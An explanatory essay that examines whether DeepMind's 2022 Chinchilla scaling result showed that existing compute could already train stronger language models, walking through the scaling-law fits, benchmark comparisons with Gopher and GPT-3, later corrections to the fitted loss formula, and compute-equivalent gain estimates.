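# Whether the 2022 Chinchilla result showed that existing compute could already train stronger language models

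## Background: compute, model size, text and the idea of an overhang

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first fix its size, then train it on specialised chips by running it over a lot of text and repeatedly adjusting it to improve its predictions. A bigger model needs more computation for each piece of text. A developer with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks therefore has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more.

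In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that the largest language models of the day were "significantly undertrained", meaning too big for the amount of text they were trained on. One of these was Gopher, built by DeepMind, where the paper was written. The DeepMind team used as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text, and Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. If Gopher's chips could have produced the better model all along, then existing computers could train stronger models than anyone had yet trained on them. AI forecasters call this kind of situation an overhang. Whether the term fits here depends on how much better a model the same chips could have produced, and on whether developers lacked anything besides the right balance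 between model size and text.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the model's size, N, is the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Tokens are the word pieces that a model trains on. In the web text used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averaged 1.4 tokens. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats, and an epoch is one full pass through a dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a D of 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, drawn from a dataset of about 500 billion. OpenAI sampled more heavily from the sources it thought best, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only 0.44 of an epoch of the filtered web pages,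 leaving more than half of that text unused.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Models are trained to lower the average loss. An average loss of 2 (in natural-log units) corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the right token. The average can never reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, though they add that small, smooth changes in loss may hide large changes in what a model can do.

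Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes, and a simple count gives it. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token, for what engineers call the forward pass. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to improve it. It calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and also how it would change with each intermediate result along the way. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

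C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. (Brown and colleagues use the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³.) A machine that performed a quadrillion operations a second would need ten years. The formula leaves out attention, which typically adds less than a tenth. Attention is the mechanism that relates the tokens of a passage to one another in a transformer, the design behind all these models. The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token.

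Since training compute depends on the product of N and D, very different models can take the same compute to train. For example, RoBERTa-Large and a smaller version of GPT-3 took roughly the same compute. RoBERTa-Large, which predates GPT-3, has 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens, while the smaller GPT-3 model has 2.7 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens.

### The advice developers followed

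For a given C, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss, and a model with that split is compute-optimal. From 2020, the standard guidance on choosing this split came from Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained many models, none above 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The best model size grew as C to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens only as C to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues restate this to mean that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. (A figure caption in the 2020 paper rounds these numbers to 5 and 2.) By the same rule, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the model about 30 times larger but only a little more than triples the text.

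Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that large models learn more from each token than small ones do. They therefore advised training a very large model and stopping early, at a loss about 10% above where it would eventually settle, rather than training a smaller model until it stopped improving. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Their study was the best evidence available in 2020, and Brown and colleagues cite it as their basis for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Later work traced the advice to errors in how Kaplan and colleagues had run and fitted their experiments.

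Other laboratories copied the recipe. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues; the last two columns are arithmetic.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
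| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

LaMDA aside, everyone trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG has three times the parameters of GPT-3 and processed slightly less text, which is stingier with data than even the 2020 advice called for. (The DeepMind team's fuller count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.)

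Chinchilla, by comparison, had 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio has since become the rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models well below 20 as undertrained, meaning too large for the text they got, and models far above it as overtrained. Overtraining is usually deliberate, because a small model is cheap to run once it has users. The survey stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Rebalancing means moving a fixed budget from parameters to tokens, as DeepMind did between Gopher and Chinchilla.

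### Two kinds of overhang

The idea of a hardware overhang goes back at least to October 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk in Munich, published as *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They asked what would hold up human-level AI longer, the machines or the programs. Sandberg (2010) set out the answer in *Why early singularities are softer*. If machines are the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about all the hardware its builders can afford, and there will be little left over for more copies. Suppose instead that the programs are the obstacle. Chips go on getting cheaper while researchers hunt for the missing insight, and when it comes the hardware is far better than the job requires. The builders can then run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. That surplus is the "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018)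 gives the definition in general form: enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Chess offers a small-scale example. The forum writer hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, reports that the modern program Stockfish plays on a 1994 desktop processor at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The desktop machine had the capacity all along, and what it lacked was the program. (Chess programs built on neural networks, hippke notes, do worse on old hardware.)

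A spending overhang can arise simply because companies are unwilling to pay for larger training runs, even when no insight is missing. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made the case for one in July 2020 in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared. He estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending about $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so they could easily afford a run a hundred times larger, at $1 billion or more. In his view, executives only had to start seeing language models as a business. Jones also considered two possible obstacles. Several such projects at once could use up Nvidia's output, and the scaling laws might not hold, since Kaplan and colleagues expected them to break down at about three times GPT-3's compute,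 give or take a factor of ten. He expected hundredfold projects within months, but they did not come, and the largest run in the table above used less than three times GPT-3's compute. If Jones had the budgets right, most of the spending overhang was still there in early 2022.

Rebalancing resembles the first kind in that the missing thing is knowledge, and differs from the second in that it costs nothing extra.

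### Why an overhang worried people

When progress depends on new chips, it is limited by how fast companies can order them, factories can make them and engineers can install them. A method that works on existing machines avoids these delays. Sandberg thought the resulting jump would be dangerous because it would be sharp and hard to foresee. After years of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the systems safe. Developers would also have a reason to cut corners, because whoever built the systems first would have a large advantage. AI Impacts adds that powerful systems would probably be numerous from the start, whereas a more expensive route would have kept them rare for a while.

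Sandberg had in mind a jump to human-level AI and beyond. Chinchilla was a far smaller advance, but it is a test case for people interested in such a jump. Any laboratory able to train a model like Gopher could get the gain on its next run after reading one paper, with no new chips and no bigger budget. If such gains can go unnoticed for two years in the field's most closely studied method, the number of chips in the world is a weaker guide than one would hope to how capable AI could soon become.

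### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case that the 2022 result revealed an overhang runs as follows.

1. The large language models of 2020 to early 2022 were undertrained.
2. The same compute could have trained a clearly stronger model.
3. Developers lacked nothing for this except knowledge of the right split between parameters and tokens.
4. The chips and the text were available.
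5. A gap of this kind deserves the name overhang.

The second premise does not follow from the first. The loss curve is almost flat near the best split of compute between model size and text, as any smooth curve is near its minimum, so a model can be noticeably too large and have only slightly higher loss. The argument therefore depends on how much worse the undertrained models were. This can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. A factor of 10 would indicate a large overhang, but a factor of 1.2 would be too small to matter much.

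On the fourth premise, the chips clearly existed, since Gopher was trained on them. It is less obvious that enough text existed, because Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as GPT-3's full dataset contained.

The answer to the fifth depends on how "compute overhang" is defined. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), a forum post, argues that the term has no agreed meaning and suggests reserving it for cases where developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Chinchilla would not qualify, because its training run was no larger than Gopher's. The LessWrong glossary entry *Computing Overhang* applies the term where new algorithms exploit existing computing power "far more efficiently than before", which can happen when the earlier algorithms were suboptimal. Rebalancing model size and training text fits that description well if the gain is large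 enough to count as "far more" efficient.

### The second claim: text in place of money

Readers also took the result to mean that future models would need much more text. Text was hardly a worry under the 2020 advice, which called for only about three times Gopher's tokens, or roughly a trillion, at a hundred times its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much of each, or 14 trillion tokens when starting from Chinchilla. They wrote that larger, high-quality datasets would play a key role in any further scaling.

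Others went further and argued that from 2022 the supply of text would replace money as the limit on better models. This would be a data bottleneck, in which a shortage of useful text holds back improvement while compute and funds are still available. Jones had assumed the opposite two years earlier. He estimated that a GPT-3 a thousand times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, noted that the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that, and said he would be surprised if data turned out to be the constraint.

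This claim is compatible with the fourth premise, that text was already available, because the two concern different scales. The premise requires enough text for one training run with the compute of 2022. The claim about a bottleneck concerns runs tens or hundreds of times larger, and it could be right even if the overhang was too small to matter.

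## What the 2022 experiments showed about undertraining

A model is undertrained only in comparison with the best model that the same compute could have produced. Showing that a model is undertrained therefore requires an estimate of that best model, which theory does not supply. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by training more than 400 transformers, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the combinations of model size and amount of text that gave the lowest loss for the compute used.

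### Three estimates of the best split

The results depend on how the learning rate is scheduled. The learning rate sets how much the parameters change at each training step, and developers lower it over the course of a run. In these experiments it followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its starting value. When the team set a schedule more than 25% longer than the run, training stopped with the learning rate still too high, and the final loss was clearly worse. A model stopped halfway through a long run therefore performs worse than it would have with a schedule matched to that length, so a fair test of a shorter training length requires a separate run with its own schedule.

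One estimate uses whole training curves. For each model size up to about 10 billion parameters, the team did four runs, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted loss against compute spent so far. The lowest loss reached at each amount of compute forms the lower envelope of these curves. At 1,500 points along the compute axis, the team recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. These points all came from the last 15% of a run, as expected if the schedule matters. Straight-line fits to them on logarithmic axes give an exponent of 0.50 for both the best model size N and the best token count D, so both grow as the square root of compute C.

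For another estimate, the team fixed compute at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. As model size increased, the final loss fell and then rose, because the smallest models could not make good use of all that text and the largest saw too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the minimum, and a line through the nine minima gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This is very direct evidence within that range of budgets, because the minima are easy to see in the plotted losses. The team repeated the exercise with four budgets on two other datasets. The parameter exponent was 0.50 for C4, a set of cleaned web pages, and 0.53 for computer code from GitHub.

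The remaining estimate comes from a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The middle term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. The team chose the five constants that best matched the final losses of their runs. To find the best split, replace D with C/6N and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens where

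α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

in other words where a 1% increase in parameters would save as much loss as a 1% increase in tokens. It follows that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α + β). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, the exponent is one half. The fitted constants gave 0.46.

The table compares the three estimates with Gopher. The fitted formula's token count is calculated from its model size and Gopher's compute.

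| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best N for Gopher's compute | Best D for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Gopher as trained | – | – | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion |

Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent for parameters at 0.73, far outside this range. Still, the agreement is less impressive than three separate confirmations would be, because the team fitted the formula to the same runs that produced the other two estimates. (Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the formula's outlying result to faults in the fit.)

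The estimates are also extrapolated a long way, since Gopher's compute was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The team noticed a slight bend in the trend, with the best model size in the larger runs somewhat smaller than the small runs alone would suggest, but left it out of their projections. If the bend continues at larger scales, Gopher was even further from the best size than the table implies.

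### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

If parameters (N) and training tokens (D) both grow as the square root of compute, their ratio stays the same at every scale. The envelope estimate of this ratio is 20.0 tokens per parameter for a model with 400 million parameters, 20.5 for one with 10 billion and 21.2 for one with a trillion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is a rounded version of these figures.

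Under the rule D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², so the best model size for a given amount of compute is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla's size and training data. For GPT-3's compute, it gives 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and for MT-NLG's, about 85 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. By this rule, GPT-3 was more than three times too large, LaMDA and Gopher about four times, and MT-NLG more than six.

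The number 20 is softer than its popularity suggests. At Gopher's compute, the formula as fitted in 2022 implies about 60 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues are also inconsistent about what it would take to make 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's size, the right choice. Their table of projections has 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but in the text they write 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They do not explain the difference. The appendix adds 4.3 trillion tokens from the fixed-compute curves, which is close to the figure in the text, and 12.0 trillion from the formula. (The FLOP figure printed next to the 12.0 trillion is ten times too small for that many tokens, presumably a misprint.)

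GPT-3 was undertrained by all of these estimates. It processed 0.3 trillion tokens, and for a model of its size the lowest estimate is 12 times that and the highest is 40 times. Training GPT-3 on enough tokens would have taken at least 12 times as much compute, so with the compute it used, OpenAI could have fixed the problem only by training a smaller model on more tokens.

### Testing the prediction

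The cleanest test is a small one in the paper's appendix. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under the envelope estimate. The DeepMind team trained a model close to each size (4.74 billion and 2.80 billion), with the same batch size, learning-rate settings and ratio of depth to width. The budget was enough to train the larger model on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

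Chinchilla was the full-scale test. The estimated best size for a model trained with Gopher's compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose 70 billion, citing the dataset and computational efficiency. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. When a test allows worked examples in the prompt, every model in the row is given the same number of examples.

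| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 | – |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 64 examples) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
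| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 |

Gopher's column is the relevant one for the premise, because GPT-3 used only about half as much compute as Chinchilla and was trained on different text. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher in exam subjects, reading and factual recall, but little or no better on several tests of common sense. It also beat MT-NLG on all but one of the tests where Hoffmann and colleagues could compare them, although MT-NLG used nearly 50% more compute by the 6ND formula.

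Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than forecasters had expected. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score anyone would reach on the test, and their predictions averaged 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure 15 months early.

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equalled it in two and did worse in four:

- college mathematics (32.0% against 37.0%)
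- econometrics (38.6% against 43.0%)
- moral scenarios (36.5% against 40.2%)
- formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%)

Guessing would score 25%, so neither model did well in any of these subjects. The results in other subjects do not support the idea that size alone helps with mathematics and logic. Chinchilla, the smaller model, scored eight points higher than the larger one in both elementary and high-school mathematics, and six points higher in abstract algebra.

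Chinchilla also scored lower than Gopher on four of the BIG-bench tasks. The gap was large on two of them, detecting dark humour (66.2% against 83.1%) and "crash blossoms", which are ambiguous newspaper headlines (47.6% against 63.6%). The other two were mathematical induction and the analysis of logical arguments. Chinchilla made very large gains on some other tasks, such as picking the odd one out, where it scored 70.9% against Gopher's 32.5%.

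Results on plain text prediction were more uniform. The team tested both models on 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They measured loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Chinchilla was better on all 19 parts, with improvements ranging from just under 3% on mathematics problems to 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg. But Jurassic-1 beat Chinchilla on two parts, the mathematics problems and a set of technical-support chat logs.

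### What weakens the comparison

Chinchilla and Gopher differ in more than size and training text. The DeepMind team trained Gopher with Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting parameters, but trained Chinchilla with a variant called AdamW and kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training. Both changes help, and when the team compared the two set-ups on a model of 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's performed clearly better. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher must therefore come from these changes rather than from rebalancing, but nobody measured how much at the scale of 70 billion parameters.

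The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also changed. The two vocabularies share 94.15% of their tokens, but the new tokenizer does not standardise special characters. The team found that this particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry.

Test leakage is harder to rule out. Four times as much training text is more likely to include the test passages, and a model may predict them well for that reason alone. Hoffmann and colleagues warn about this for the Pile and similar measurements. They put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and factual questions, where they consider leakage less of a concern, though they do not claim it is absent.

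Chinchilla and Gopher also used only roughly equal training compute. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, 17% more than for Gopher, though fuller counts for Gopher range from 5.76 to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Finally, the experiments included only two large runs, which is enough to show that one model was better than the other but not to find the best model size. The team trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, and tested no models between it and the much smaller ones used for the estimates.

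These problems make it hard to say how much rebalancing helped, but they do much less to weaken the claim that Gopher was too big. The loss curves at fixed compute and the pair of models trained with 10²¹ FLOP support the same conclusion as Chinchilla, and neither comparison involves a switch from Adam to AdamW.

### How the rule has held up

A rule that comes from one team's experiments could rest on a slip in that team's bookkeeping, and there may have been one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the 2022 paper lists the parameter count of 50 models along with their dimensions, and that the two do not match. Calculating the counts from the dimensions by the standard formula gives a different number for every model. The discrepancy averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. (Counting five blocks of attention parameters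 per layer where the standard formula has four reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts.)

Schaeffer and colleagues then refitted the loss formula to the 2022 data with three sets of counts: the listed ones, the standard ones and the ones with the extra block. They used the code from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. The best ratio was near 20 tokens per parameter each time, so the formula's estimate is now consistent with the other two. The ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty is too wide to draw a firm conclusion from this.

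Schaeffer and colleagues also introduced deliberate errors into the parameter counts to see which would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number shifts the best ratio of tokens to parameters but leaves it constant across scales. Random noise mostly widens the error bars. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model has a more serious effect, because it changes small models proportionally far more than large ones, and the best ratio then rises or falls with compute. The largest additions they tried, about 40 million parameters, were nearly the size of the smallest model. Such errors are realistic, since researchers differ on whether to count the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. They conclude that practitioners can still rely on the 2022 advice. Their study gives reason to trust the arithmetic, but it reuses the old runs, so it cannot show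 whether models trained on other text or with newer methods would behave the same way.

For that one needs new runs, and two groups at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, published some in 2026. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the shape of the loss formula. In the 2022 version the penalties for limited size and limited text simply add up, which implies that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model sees a little text or a lot. Their measurements contradict this: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They propose

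L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

where the additional exponent k ties size and text together. With k = 1 it is the 2022 formula again.

The evidence comes from two sets of models. The first, published by another group, covers 404 combinations of model size and amount of training text, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The second, from Meta, covers 134 combinations, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. The researchers fitted both formulas to part of each set and predicted the rest. For larger models or longer training than the formulas had been fitted on, the new formula cut the average error by a factor of roughly two to three, for example from 1.48% to 0.47%. For runs well beyond the fitted data in both model size and training length, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's set, but only from 2.46% to 2.31%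 on the other.

The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on these two sets, well below 1. This matters for choosing model size because the two formulas can give very different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters even when both fit the existing data fairly well. On the larger set, the ratios differ by about a factor of ten at ten times the compute covered by the data, and Videau and colleagues estimate a hundredfold difference at the compute used for today's largest models. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on the larger set but rises on Meta's own.

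Even if the rule of 20 could be wrong by a factor of ten, it still seems likely that Gopher was trained on too few tokens for its size. First, on the original 2022 measurements k is much nearer to 1 (0.77 to 0.90, a range that also covers a separate set of models trained on code), and the new formula predicts those measurements about as well as the old one. Second, Videau and colleagues divide the larger set into rough thirds, and label ratios of 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter "undertrained" and ratios of 10 to 40 "optimal". GPT-3, Gopher and the other large models of 2020 to early 2022 had ratios between 0.5 and 1.7, below even the undertrained group.

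The growth rates also hold up better than the ratio. On the larger set, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls roughly as C to the power −0.11 under the new formula, or −0.15 at the steepest when the researchers estimate it from the losses without a formula. Since the exponents for N and D add up to 1, this gives a parameter exponent of 0.56 to 0.58. The constants fitted to Meta's own set imply about 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at similar but not identical rates, and the 2020 estimate of 0.73 is still much too high.

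The other group at FAIR asked whether tokens are the right unit for measuring training data. One tokenizer might cut a sentence into 20 pieces and another into 30, so 20 tokens per parameter can mean different amounts of text. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured text in bytes instead (an ordinary English letter takes one byte). They trained 988 models whose average number of bytes per token could be set, from 1 to 12, and another 320 with conventional tokenizers. The models ranged from 50 million to nearly 7 billion parameters and the budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they found the balance of model size and training data that gave the lowest loss, much as the DeepMind team had done.

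For English, the best amount of training text was close to 60 bytes per parameter, regardless of how the text was tokenized. This equals 20 tokens per parameter only if a token averages 3 bytes. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on English text, so the equivalent is about 13 tokens per parameter, while a model that reads one byte at a time needs 60. A developer who switches tokenizers but keeps to 20 tokens per parameter will therefore unintentionally change the amount of text per parameter.

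When text is measured in bytes, the best model size and the best amount of text grow at nearly the same rate with compute. The best amount of text grows as compute to the power 0.475 in the adjustable models (95% interval 0.467 to 0.483) and 0.501 in the conventional ones (0.471 to 0.532). The 0.475 exponent is reliably below one half, but ten times the compute reduces the best number of bytes per parameter by only about 11%. Limisiewicz and colleagues used the same learning rate for every run rather than tuning it to the compute budget, which makes these results less certain.

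The best ratio of training data to parameters also varies when the data is measured in bytes. At 10²⁰ FLOP it was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian, whose alphabet takes more bytes per letter. The researchers also trained models on English text with a meaningless byte inserted between the real ones. The best ratio rose from 62 to 91, whereas it would have doubled to 124 if only the amount of real text mattered.

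The 60-byte figure can still be used to check whether Gopher was undertrained, without relying on the DeepMind team's runs or tokenizer. If Gopher's tokens averaged four or five bytes, it trained on roughly five bytes of text per parameter, about a twelfth of the amount recommended for English based on the newer experiments.

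## How much stronger a model the same compute could train

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The loss formula from the 2022 experiments can be used to estimate how much better a model DeepMind could have trained with the same compute, because it gives a loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text.

### Gopher and Chinchilla in the published formula

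Hoffmann and colleagues printed the fitted formula as

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Its terms, in order, are the unavoidable loss and the penalties for limited size and limited text. Here they are for three models, rounded to three decimals:

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
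| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss | 2.002 | 1.993 | 1.937 |

More than four fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031 compared with Gopher's, but its extra text lowers it by 0.088, so its loss is 0.057 lower overall.

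### From loss to compute

A difference of 0.057 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the reduction in compute needed to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, since a method may help large training runs more than small ones.

To find the gain for Gopher, look for the cheapest model with the same loss. This is the model for which α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size penalty has to make up 0.28/0.62, or 45%, of the total, and the text penalty the other 55%. Gopher's penalties add up to 0.303, so its cheapest equivalent has a size penalty of 0.137 and a text penalty of 0.166. Solving each term for the quantity in it gives

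N = (406.4/0.137)^(1/0.34) ≈ 16 billion parameters,

D = (410.7/0.166)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens.

By the 6ND formula, training this model takes 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP, while Gopher took 5.04 × 10²³. The gain is 3.9.

For GPT-3, the same steps give a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3, a gain of 3.0. The formula as printed in 2022 therefore implied that a model less than a tenth of GPT-3's size could match it with a third of the compute.

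### Two faults in the 2022 fit

The DeepMind team chose the five constants with an optimizer, a program that starts from a guess and keeps adjusting it until the error stops falling. They ran it from 4,500 starting points arranged in a grid and kept the best result. (*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the limits and spacing of this grid as "entirely heuristic".)

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to reproduce the fit. They worked from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs this way and fitted the formula to 240, leaving out five with unusually high losses. The printed constants matched these data poorly, for two reasons.

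One is rounding. The printed paper gives the exponent on D as 0.28, but its source files, which anyone can download, give 0.2849. Because D is a number like 100 billion, the rounding makes the text penalty about 13% too high.

The other is that the optimizer stopped too soon. The DeepMind team averaged the error over the training runs when they should have added it up. An average over hundreds of runs is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the remaining improvements were small enough to make the program stop while the constants were still some way from their best values. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this after Epoch AI published the first version of its analysis.

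Early stopping also explains why the original range for the exponent on model size was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would take about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated the range by refitting the formula to many random subsets of their data, but each refit stopped almost where it started, so the answers hardly varied.

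With the optimizer run to the end, the formula becomes

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

### The same sums with corrected constants

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 2.009 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Under the corrected fit, Gopher's predicted loss barely changes, but the gap between it and Chinchilla's lower predicted loss shrinks from 0.057 to 0.026. The corrected fit attributes more of the loss to the unpredictability of text itself, and only about half as much to Gopher's limited training text as the original fit did, so adding text would reduce the loss by less.

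Since the two exponents are now almost equal, the cheapest model has nearly equal penalties, 51% for size and 49% for text. Gopher's penalties add up to 0.1824, which splits into 0.0935 and 0.0889:

N = (482.01/0.0935)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 47 billion parameters,

D = (2085.43/0.0889)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 885 billion tokens.

The model that matches Gopher with the least compute takes 2.50 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the gain for Gopher is 2.0. The equivalent model for GPT-3 has 41 billion parameters and 777 billion training tokens, which takes 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP, a gain of 1.6. Both equivalent models have about 19 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla is almost exactly compute-optimal under the corrected formula, but under the printed formula a smaller model could have matched it with about a sixth less compute.

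The next table adds two larger models, MT-NLG and PaLM. PaLM is a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. The middle column uses the constants from the paper's source files, which separates the effect of rounding from the effect of early stopping.

| Model | Gain, printed constants | Gain, unrounded 2022 constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
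| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

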